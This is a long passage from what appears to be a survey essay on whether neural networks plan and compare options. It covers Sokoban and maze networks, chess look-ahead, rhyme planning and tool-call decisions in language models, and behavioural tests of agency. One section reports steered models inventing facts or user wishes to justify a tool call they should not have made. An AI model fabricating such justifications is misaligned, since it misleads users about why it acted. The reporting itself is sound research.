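The experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network took the short route. The experimenters then added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each type, for vectors from trained probes and for random vectors.

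| Layer edited | Player's route, trained | Player's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases. Their results for the player's route had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so a few of them must have worked quite often. Apparently it is not very hard to push a network off the route it would otherwise take. But the trained vectors did much better in nearly every case, and the probes showed that the plan itself had changed. The experimenters marked only the start of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

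This is good evidence that the network acts on its plan. It is weaker evidence of choosing, because the edit removed the short route from consideration, and a network that simply follows whatever route is left would also have taken the long one.

### Harder levels and extra time

Bush and colleagues built their steering levels by hand, and most require little foresight. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe for the boxes predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. When they edited the activations to send a box in a different direction, it went that way 49% of the time on average. The figure rose to 82% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box.

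The network tended to resist edits that would have trapped a box against a wall. It may have represented what would happen next and rejected the push, but a fixed rule against pushing boxes into walls would have the same effect. The experimenters also edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the plan still conflicted with the edit. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

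Their probe for the player's own movements was fairly accurate, scoring 72 out of 100 against 86 for the box probe, but editing the activations with it changed the player's move as intended only 7% of the time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced part of the problem to the probes, which had also picked up activations that were merely correlated with the plan. Editing the right activations directly raised the best-case figure for the player's moves from 21% to 53%. The remaining failures seem to occur because the player's path matters only when the player is not pushing a box. That probably also explains why Bush and colleagues could redirect the player so easily, since the player in their levels was walking to the boxes. A failed edit may therefore mean that the network doesn't use the information, or that the researcher edited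 the wrong activations or chose the wrong moment.

In the 2024 experiments, giving the network six extra time steps at the start also raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, without them it put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

The network sometimes gains time to plan by walking the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Like the rats' looking back and forth at a junction, this could be mere dithering, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan's accuracy improved by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other levels. Giving the network six free steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, those networks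 replaced much of the circling with standing still.

### Comparing routes or growing one

A network could improve its plan over time without comparing two plans. It might extend a single route from the box until it reaches a target, backing up whenever it hits a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They found no activations that represented a plan's value. The levels that benefited from extra time were also not the ones on which A*, a standard search program, examined the most positions.

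The 2025 study examined the network's weights directly. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of these channels, the numbers represent parts of a path. For example, a channel for "box moves right" is high at squares from which the network will push a box to the right. When Taufeeque and colleagues cleared what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 58%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%, while clearing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41%.

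The network starts short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. At each tick, a small pattern of weights extends every piece, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Each piece usually continues straight and turns when it can't. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the last few steps of a dead end and lets another route take over.

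If two routes start at the same box but go in different directions, they suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, one going down first and the other going right first, the network initially represented both. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the experimenters removed the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents alternatives at the same time, which the 2024 study had failed to find, and has a specific mechanism for settling on one.

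But the strength of a route's activations doesn't represent how much reward the route would bring. The network loses 0.1 points with every step, so a longer route is worth less, yet its activations are no weaker. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is finished first. Suppose one route has 6 squares and another has 10, and each grows by one square per tick from both ends. The shorter route joins up after 3 ticks and the longer one after 5, and by then the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

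They still see the path channels as similar to a value function, a record of how good each move is, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning of its own. That seems fair if the goal is to find a route that works. As a comparison of what the routes are worth, though, the process is crude. Water that pours into a maze also finds the shortest way out first, without comparing any distances. If the rules changed so that crossing certain squares on the short route cost a lot, nothing in this mechanism would make the network switch until someone retrained it. (Frozen policies fail the causal definition of agents for a similar reason.)

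This gradual planning seems to work in networks of various shapes. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied probes for the player's moves to several new recurrent Sokoban networks. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and solved almost the same share of levels.

### Moving the cheese

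Editing activations can also redirect a network without revealing any plan. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Predictions of its choice based on three distances in the maze were correct 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

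About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in that different maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. Places far from the usual path to the corner were hard to target, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track it too.

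Like turning a thermostat's dial, the edit changes what the system heads for but doesn't show how the system gets there. A network with the rule "take the turn that leads to the cheese signal" would respond the same way. These mazes also have only one direct route to each square, so the mouse never has to compare two routes to the same place. At the fork, it has to go towards either the cheese or the corner, but the stronger of two tendencies could determine which.

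The signal may not represent how much the cheese is worth. Subtracting the activations that the cheese produces made the mouse much less likely to go for it, and the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding those activations a second time had no effect.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally searches through many future positions, using a neural network to suggest moves. The network can also play without the search. It then processes the board once and gives every legal move a probability, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network represents later moves when it plays this way.

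The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. Each has one winning line, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could edit one square at a time. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where it preferred a different move. Then they copied one square's activations from the altered board into the run on the original, a method called activation patching. If the probability of the right move drops, that square held information the network used to choose that move.

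Patching the square where the follow-up would land had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, it reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the player's first move lands, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% only to 37%.

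Networks of this kind have attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. One head often links the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. Cutting this single link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the follow-up was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information away from the rook's landing square. The network could still represent the rook's arrival there, but not what the rook would attack next. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. The network's first move therefore seems to depend on what a later move would achieve, and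 a thermostat has no equivalent process.

A probe could also predict the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, although looking ahead in chess would seem to require predicting the reply. This may be because the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions where looking ahead was especially likely, and say they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

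Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and to alternative lines. The player's third and fourth moves in a line also left traces in the network, but the fourth was hard to read and seemed close to the limit. Cruz then studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good moves about equal probability. Patching the landing square of one move made the other more likely. Patching the landing square of the follow-up in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

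Part of this apparent weighing of one line against another would occur even if the network worked out each move's score separately. The network turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's probability. Picking the highest score could still be a simple comparison, like the contest between a monkey's two juice signals, if each score reflects where its move leads. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

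### When the right move loses

The scores seem to be largely separate. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the activations of a newer Leela network into thousands of simpler features, many with a clear meaning in chess. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that affected it most. On average, 7% of the combined features were in both sets, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Where the network clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, and features for the other move by 2%.

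In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook, and copied it onto the pawn's square. The probability that the network would capture with the queen fell from 29% to 9%. The capture would not be checkmate if a rook defended that square, so this is close to the ideal test of changing one expected outcome and seeing the action change to suit. But the feature describes the current board, so the network may have learned to keep its queen off defended squares without representing what would happen next.

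The same position is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network compares outcomes. No outcome is better than immediate checkmate, yet even before the edit, the network gave a different capture a higher probability (36%) than the winning move. Removing one of White's own pawns that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the winning move's probability to 92%.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They checked which move the network would have made if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some layer but not at the end, and nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The network still showed the signs of looking ahead in these puzzles. A probe could read the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with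 90% in puzzles the network solved, and cutting the link from the follow-up to the first move still made the right move less likely.

The late layers seem to favour safe moves, but the solution to these puzzles was usually a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network steered in the same way solved 519 it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved before. Steering with random vectors helped much less.

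The network also has a second output, which estimates each side's chances in a position. In 97% of the failed puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move the network chose. In these cases, the network's choice of move did not follow its ratings of the resulting positions. Two processes may be competing in the network, much as habits and goals do in an overtrained rat. A researcher who had found the winning line inside the network and shown that it affected the output would still have mispredicted the network's move.

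## When a language model settles on its choice

A chess network produces its move in one pass through its layers, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models also write pages of reasoning first. A model could settle on its choice before it writes anything, partway through the reasoning, or only at the end. Timing matters because a written comparison of two options is weak evidence of choosing if the model had already picked one.

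### A rhyme before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, chose a rhyme before it reached the end of the line. They asked it for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

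To look inside the model, researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million features, many of which represent a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which in turn activated the features for the two candidate words.

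The researchers then edited the real model at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model became more likely to end the line with "habit", and the earlier words changed too. One result was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which omits the word "like". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like", so the model was choosing earlier words to lead to the last one. A similar edit could introduce a word unrelated to the poem, such as "green". In 25 randomly selected poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The edit worked only at the line break.

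Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also say the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are among the successes. So the experiment shows that a model can pick its rhyme in advance, but not how often models do.

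The experiment also does not show that the model compared the candidates. Two were active together, but the experiment did not identify any signal for how good each finished line would be. The model may have produced "rabbit" simply because the word goes with carrots and hunger. Suppressing "rabbit" left only the other candidate, much as blocking the short route in Sokoban left only the long one.

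### Looking back at the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took a model's average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added one and a half times the difference at a single token. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

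Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. They gave each model one of its own second lines, without the first line or the last word, and had it fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui (2026) reached a narrower conclusion in *Where's the Plan?*. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models from all three families they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, up to 63% of the completed lines took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In every other model, including a Llama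 model with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in these models.

Most of the models therefore encoded the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there. They seem to retrieve it from the word they have to rhyme with whenever they need it.

The two results conflict less than they seem. Maar and colleagues steered each model at whichever position and layer worked best, which could be the rhyme word itself. Changing how a model represents that word is close to giving it a different first line, so it will write a different second line whether or not it has picked the last word in advance. The changes earlier in the second line are better evidence of a plan, but a rough idea of the sound to aim for might be enough to cause them.

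### Reading a decision before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a decision that AI agents make all the time: whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or answer without one. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions, When2Call and BFCL. A probe predicted whether the model would call a tool from the model's activations just before it wrote its first word of reasoning.

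They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite its name, it has a simple meaning:

AUROC = the chance that a random case with a tool call gets a higher score from the probe than a random case without one

Suppose the probe assigns scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two cases with tool calls, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two cases without them. There are four ways to pair a case of one kind with a case of the other. The case with the tool call scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Always giving the more common answer can raise a probe's accuracy but not its AUROC.

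Before any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions, and above 0.95 in three of these four settings. It dipped early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's first and last readings agreed in over 80% of cases.

To test whether this early signal affects the decision, the researchers steered the models towards or away from a tool call. The steering vector was the average of the activations before a tool call minus the average before a decision not to call one. The table shows how many of 100 decisions in each setting changed under the strongest steering.

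| Model and questions | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all, so the effect did not come from general disruption.

The written reasoning often contained excuses for the change. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it identified the same problem but justified using the tool anyway and set the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted the steered answers by how they differed from the originals. They agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had added a tool call on When2Call, and in 53 of these it had invented facts or user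 wishes to support the call.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that models can decide first and reason afterwards. Their steering experiment does not quite establish this, because they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, and it may have changed the decision by influencing each sentence. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the strongest steering added a tool call in only 29% of When2Call cases, compared with 62% when it reasoned. If the model had fully decided before it began writing, reasoning should not have made it so much easier to steer.

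### What the words alone give away

A high AUROC before the reasoning could also mean that the probe is predicting the answer from the input, as a probe might have done with the Sokoban board. A request and a list of tools may make a decision easy to predict before the model has made it.

When2Call includes questions for which the list of tools may be empty, and a probe that detects an empty list can easily predict that the model won't call a tool. In BFCL, the cases with suitable tools and the cases with unsuitable ones come from separate collections, which may differ in other ways. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline, a classifier that makes the same prediction from the prompt without seeing any activations. Such a baseline would show how well these clues predict the model's choice.

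The results in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) look very different. Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. It might speak up, for example, when the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The baseline is a simple classifier that uses word counts and gives rarer words more weight.

| What the probe reads | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
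| Reasoning model, before its reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning model, after its reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Model trained to answer at once | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the model began reasoning, the probe predicted its decision barely better than word counts did. The probe did no better a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and could predict the decision only at the end. By then, the model may have written down its conclusion, so the probe could simply be detecting that text. When Mendi and Bent trained a copy of the model to answer without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision straight away.

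They also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format, since this model nearly always speaks when it has no reasoning. After they accounted for this, the first half of the model's own reasoning still had a modest but reliable influence on its decisions.

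Both papers could be right about their own models. It is easy to see that a volume control cannot play a song, but spotting a wrong deadline may take some reasoning. A model may settle easy cases as it reads them and hard ones later. It may also start with a leaning that its reasoning can overturn, which would fit the cases where the first and last probes on tool calls disagreed.

Differences in method could also explain much of the gap. Mendi and Bent found that their own early signal looked stronger when they mixed different kinds of conversation, because the probe could tell the kinds apart without reading a decision, so they compared only conversations of the same kind. They did find a modest early signal beyond the text-only baseline in full conversations, but the figures above come from short reconstructed ones.

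An obvious next step would be to run the same baseline on the tool-calling questions, with similar lists of tools in every case. That might not settle the matter, because word counts are a poor measure of how much a prompt reveals about the decision. A model could understand that no tool fits the request before it has decided what to do, and that understanding could be enough to beat the word counts easily. A stronger baseline would use another language model to read the prompt and predict the decision.

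### Swapping the reasoning

Researchers can interrupt a model and ask for its answer instead of reading a decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b in a maze with a key and a locked door, like the ones Arghal and colleagues had used. For each of 1,276 moves, they stopped the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning and measured the probability it gave to left, right, up and down.

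On average, the move the model eventually made had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed about six times before it settled. The median move was settled almost exactly halfway through the reasoning, and moves were often settled hundreds of tokens before the model stated them.

The settling point can be identified only in hindsight, so this doesn't establish that half of the reasoning is for show. Every sequence of preferences has a last change, but someone watching the model at that moment could not know it was the last. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its favourite still had a 9% chance of changing later.

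Okcu and colleagues then took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the reasoning's original decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they attached. It gave the move from the prompt's original decision only 0.13 to 0.17.

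The written reasoning therefore influences the decision. But the result counts against the idea that the model compares outcomes when it acts. The borrowed reasoning usually described a different position or stage of the task, while the prompt still showed the correct one. A model that worked out where each move would lead from its real position should have detected the mismatch. However, the experimenters required an immediate answer, and the model might have corrected itself with more time.

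The experimenters could also change the model's choice by adding one sentence, which said that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up move to be correct. How often the model switched depended on how strongly it already favoured the move it would otherwise have made.

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
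| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the favourite only 9.6% of the time. The model's preference was thus harder to change once it had settled, but a bare assertion still changed it more than half the time.

Editing activations worked much less well. The experimenters could read how decided the model was from its last dozen reasoning tokens, but steering those tokens towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than using a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases at best. The edits probably had little effect partly because they left the rest of the reasoning in place for the model to reread, just as most of Ma and Rui's models could look back at the rhyme word. Esakkiraja and colleagues had applied their vector throughout the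 reasoning, which may be why it had a much larger effect.

The model's preference also did not usually change after a change in what it reported about the maze. At each point, the experimenters asked it six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. In 66 of the 161 cases in which its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were still correct. In three other examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into the wall anyway, so a model can know what an action leads to without acting on that knowledge.

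### Looking for the path not taken

These experiments mostly track the option the model chooses. To find out whether a model compares its options, researchers also need to look for the ones it rejects. Recordings from the rat hippocampus sometimes show a path that the rat then doesn't take. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for something similar in Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google.

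The model read the rules of a small imaginary world and answered only "A" or "B". Each action began a chain of states with arbitrary names, and each chain ended in a reward. A world might look like this:

```
A --> k3 --> m7 --> p4 --> end of path, reward 8
B --> r1 --> t5 --> w2 --> end of path, reward 3
```

The prompt listed the individual steps, so the model had to connect them. In this example, the correct answer is "A". Sion used a probe on the activations just before the answer to try to pick out, from the six states in the middle of the two paths, t5, the second state on the path the model was about to reject.

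In an earlier version of the test, the model had to name the last state on the rejected path. Sion dropped this question after finding that this state had the lowest reward in the prompt in all 300 trial worlds. Anyone could have found it by looking for the smallest number, without following a path.

Sion preregistered the main test, fixing the method and the standard for success in advance, and ran it once on data that had stayed sealed until then. The probe had to be right in both members of a pair of worlds that differed in the rejected path. Independent guesses would succeed in 1/36 of pairs (2.8%). The probe clearly failed the test, succeeding in 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's answer, succeeded in 19.5%.

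The probe was at least partly at fault. It represented each name by a fixed vector that ignored the rest of the prompt, and it could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen path, which the prompt gives explicitly. Sion therefore replaced the fixed vectors with the model's activations at each name in the prompt, and the success rate on pairs in the development data rose to 0.688.

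Sion found another possible explanation for this apparent discovery. Only two states, m7 and t5, are two steps from the start, so a probe that recognises m7 as part of the chosen path can name t5 by elimination, without any information about the rejected path. A control that worked this way succeeded in 81.8% of pairs, more than the probe that was supposed to read the rejected path directly.

Sion repaired the design by making each path fork after its first state. On the rejected path, r1 might lead to both t5 and v8, with t5 continuing to the reward and v8 to a dead end. In the paired world, t5 and v8 swap roles. The model's answer and the list of names stay the same. The model reads both names before it reaches the first changed rule, so its activations at those names are identical in the two worlds. A decoder that uses only the answer and these activations must give the same reply in both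 worlds, so it can be right only half the time.

Sion also changed the standard for success, scoring each world separately against 0.5. The original rule scored whether the decoder got both worlds of a pair right and treated 0.25 as chance, because two independent coin flips are both right a quarter of the time. But a decoder with no relevant information can still give opposite answers in the two worlds, and it then gets both right half the time. In a simulation of such a decoder, the original rule produced a false positive every time.

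The first run with the new design was inconclusive because the probe failed a check on whether it could read the chosen path. With more data and a different layer, the probe identified the first chosen state among 12 candidates 89% of the time and the continuation of the chosen path 76% of the time. For the rejected path, its accuracy was 52.1% (*p* = 0.18), which means that if the activations contained nothing the probe could use, it would do at least this well about 18% of the time.

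The model may still process the path it rejects. Sion tested one model with one kind of probe at one point in the text. The model may have followed the rejected path earlier, while processing the rules, or represented it in a form that the probe cannot read. The test could also have missed a small effect. Sion estimates that even a new test with 600 families of worlds would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. When the changed rules came before the names, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 0.703. Some information about that path was therefore readable in this arrangement, but it may have been part of the model's general representation of the world and played no role in its choice.

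t5 may also have been the wrong thing to look for. To prefer A, a model needs to represent that B leads to a smaller reward, but it doesn't need to retain the states in between. A person who has compared two train journeys may remember which was cheaper and forget where each train stopped. In exploratory work, Sion could read the reward gap from the activations fairly accurately (about 0.93). The gap is closer to what a comparison requires, but the prompt contains the rewards, so the result needs a text-only baseline before it can be good evidence of comparison.

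*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model's activations reveal about a correct route it did not take, compared with an unrelated decoy. On short path-finding problems, they revealed 7.6 times as much about the unused route as about the decoy in a model trained to predict the next token, and 6.3 times as much in one trained to predict several tokens. On long problems, the ratios were only 1.5 and 1.8. Models can evidently carry information about routes they don't use, but both routes were correct, so a model could keep them available without ranking them.

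### What a comparison would look like

Evidence that the model compares its options should therefore concern the value of the rejected option. In the world where A leads to a reward of 8 and B to 3, a researcher would first look for a signal that rises and falls with B's reward while the model still answers "A". The signal should predict that reward better than a baseline that reads only the prompt, and it should pass the kind of control that exposed Sion's elimination problem.

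The researcher would then change only the signal. Raising B's represented reward from 3 to 6 should not change the answer, because A is still better. Raising it to 10 should make the model answer "B", unless the researcher also raises A's reward, say to 12. A real network is unlikely to switch at exact thresholds, but the edit needed to change the answer should grow with the gap between the rewards.

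An edit that only pushes the model towards saying "B" could look much the same, since a stronger preference for A would also take a stronger push to overcome. Swapping the letters would distinguish such a push from a change to the reward. If A now leads to the path with the smaller reward, the same edit to that path's reward should make the model answer "A". The monkey experiment used similar logic, since the same current favoured one juice or the other depending on the range of amounts on offer. Sion also calls for interventions on the representation of a candidate future, but did not carry any out.

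A model that reasons in writing may compare its options in the text, where the comparison is much easier to edit. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence that told the model which move was correct, but a model can obey such a sentence without comparing anything. A better edit would change a reported outcome and let the model draw the conclusion. Suppose a model has looked up two equally good trains, costing £40 and £55, and has noted both prices but not yet picked one. Changing £55 to £45 in its notes should not affect which ticket it buys, but changing it to £35 should. A model that had settled on the £40 train before looking up the prices would buy the same ticket in both cases.

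## Where the tests disagree, and how to audit a model

A system can pass one test for choosing and fail another. The table applies four tests to seven systems. "Yes" means that, by that test, the system acts for the sake of an outcome. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from how the test works, where no published study gives one. The self-tuning thermostat compares hours with its switch on to hours with it off. The lookup table is a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation.

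| System | Causal definition | Prediction score | Devaluation | Internal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | usually no | no* | no* |
| Thermostat | no, unless its designer counts | borderline against rules, full marks against chance* | seems to pass* | no* |
| Self-tuning thermostat | yes* | high* | yes* | yes, on a tiny scale* |
| Lookup table | depends on whether telling it counts* | high* | yes* | no* |
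| Overtrained rat | yes, once it has relearned* | high while it wants the food* | no | sensitivity to the food's value returns |
| Frozen Sokoban network | no, unless its training counts* | high* | no* | partly |
| Language model | depends on whether telling it counts* | high on easy tasks* | no full test yet | partly |

The prediction score can go wrong even for a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly. Kenton and colleagues object that comparing goals with rules considers only what a system actually does, so the method may count the rock as an agent because it is ideal for stopping water. The score depends on what the observer calls a decision. If the rock's size counts as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the rock the maximum score of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the rock has no options, it scores 0. The causal test avoids this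 problem because the rock never adapts.

The overtrained rat gets different results on the two tests because the causal test gives it time to relearn and the devaluation test does not. For a model already in use, the devaluation result matters more because the model may do harm long before anyone retrains it.

The frozen Sokoban network follows an edited plan but would not adapt if its pushes had different effects. Both can be true because the network plans with a fixed representation of how boxes move.

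The self-tuning thermostat is harder to classify because it seems to pass every test. Suppose it has learned that its machine is a cooler, and someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 10 in a 17-degree room. An ordinary thermostat would switch the cooler off. This one switches it on, combining what it has learned about the machine with the new setting. If a researcher swapped its two stored averages, it would run the machine at the wrong times until new measurements corrected the error. It compares two outcomes only when it sets its rule, then follows that rule without comparing anything. As with the rat, it may be fair to call it a chooser when it sets the rule and a mechanism the rest of the time.

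*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes that a system's rules must change with its own history for it to be an agent. This condition, which the paper treats as necessary but not sufficient, would separate the two thermostats. A system with memory still fails if its rules for using that memory stay fixed. The paper describes ordinary thermostats as memoryless in one place and as having memory in another, but they fail either way. The condition is a poor test for choosing because it would also seem to exclude every network with frozen weights, including one that weighs up its options each time it acts.

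If the lookup table's replies are copied from the language model, no behavioural test can tell the two apart. Ned Block used a lookup table to argue that behaviour alone is never enough to show that a system is intelligent.

### A machine made of recorded conversations

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say, and store the list in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine repeats this with the conversations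 that begin with everything typed so far.

The machine passes an hour-long test, and longer recordings would let it pass a longer one. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but the grandmasters think of all his moves.

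The same trick defeats any finite set of behavioural tests for choosing. The programmers could include conversations in which someone swaps two buttons, spoils a reward or disconnects the controls, and record what a sensible chooser would do in each. A researcher can rule out the machine only by looking inside it, where nothing represents the value of cheese. Editing one recording changes the reply in one conversation, whereas changing how much a chooser values cheese should affect every decision where cheese is at stake.

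*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, disqualifies it.

### Too big to build

The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build the table. He considers this objection himself and estimates that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of 100 such sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

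Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation a table could cover. Each extra bit of information in the conversation doubles the number of entries the table needs, so:

longest test = log₂(storage in bits) / (bits of conversation per second)

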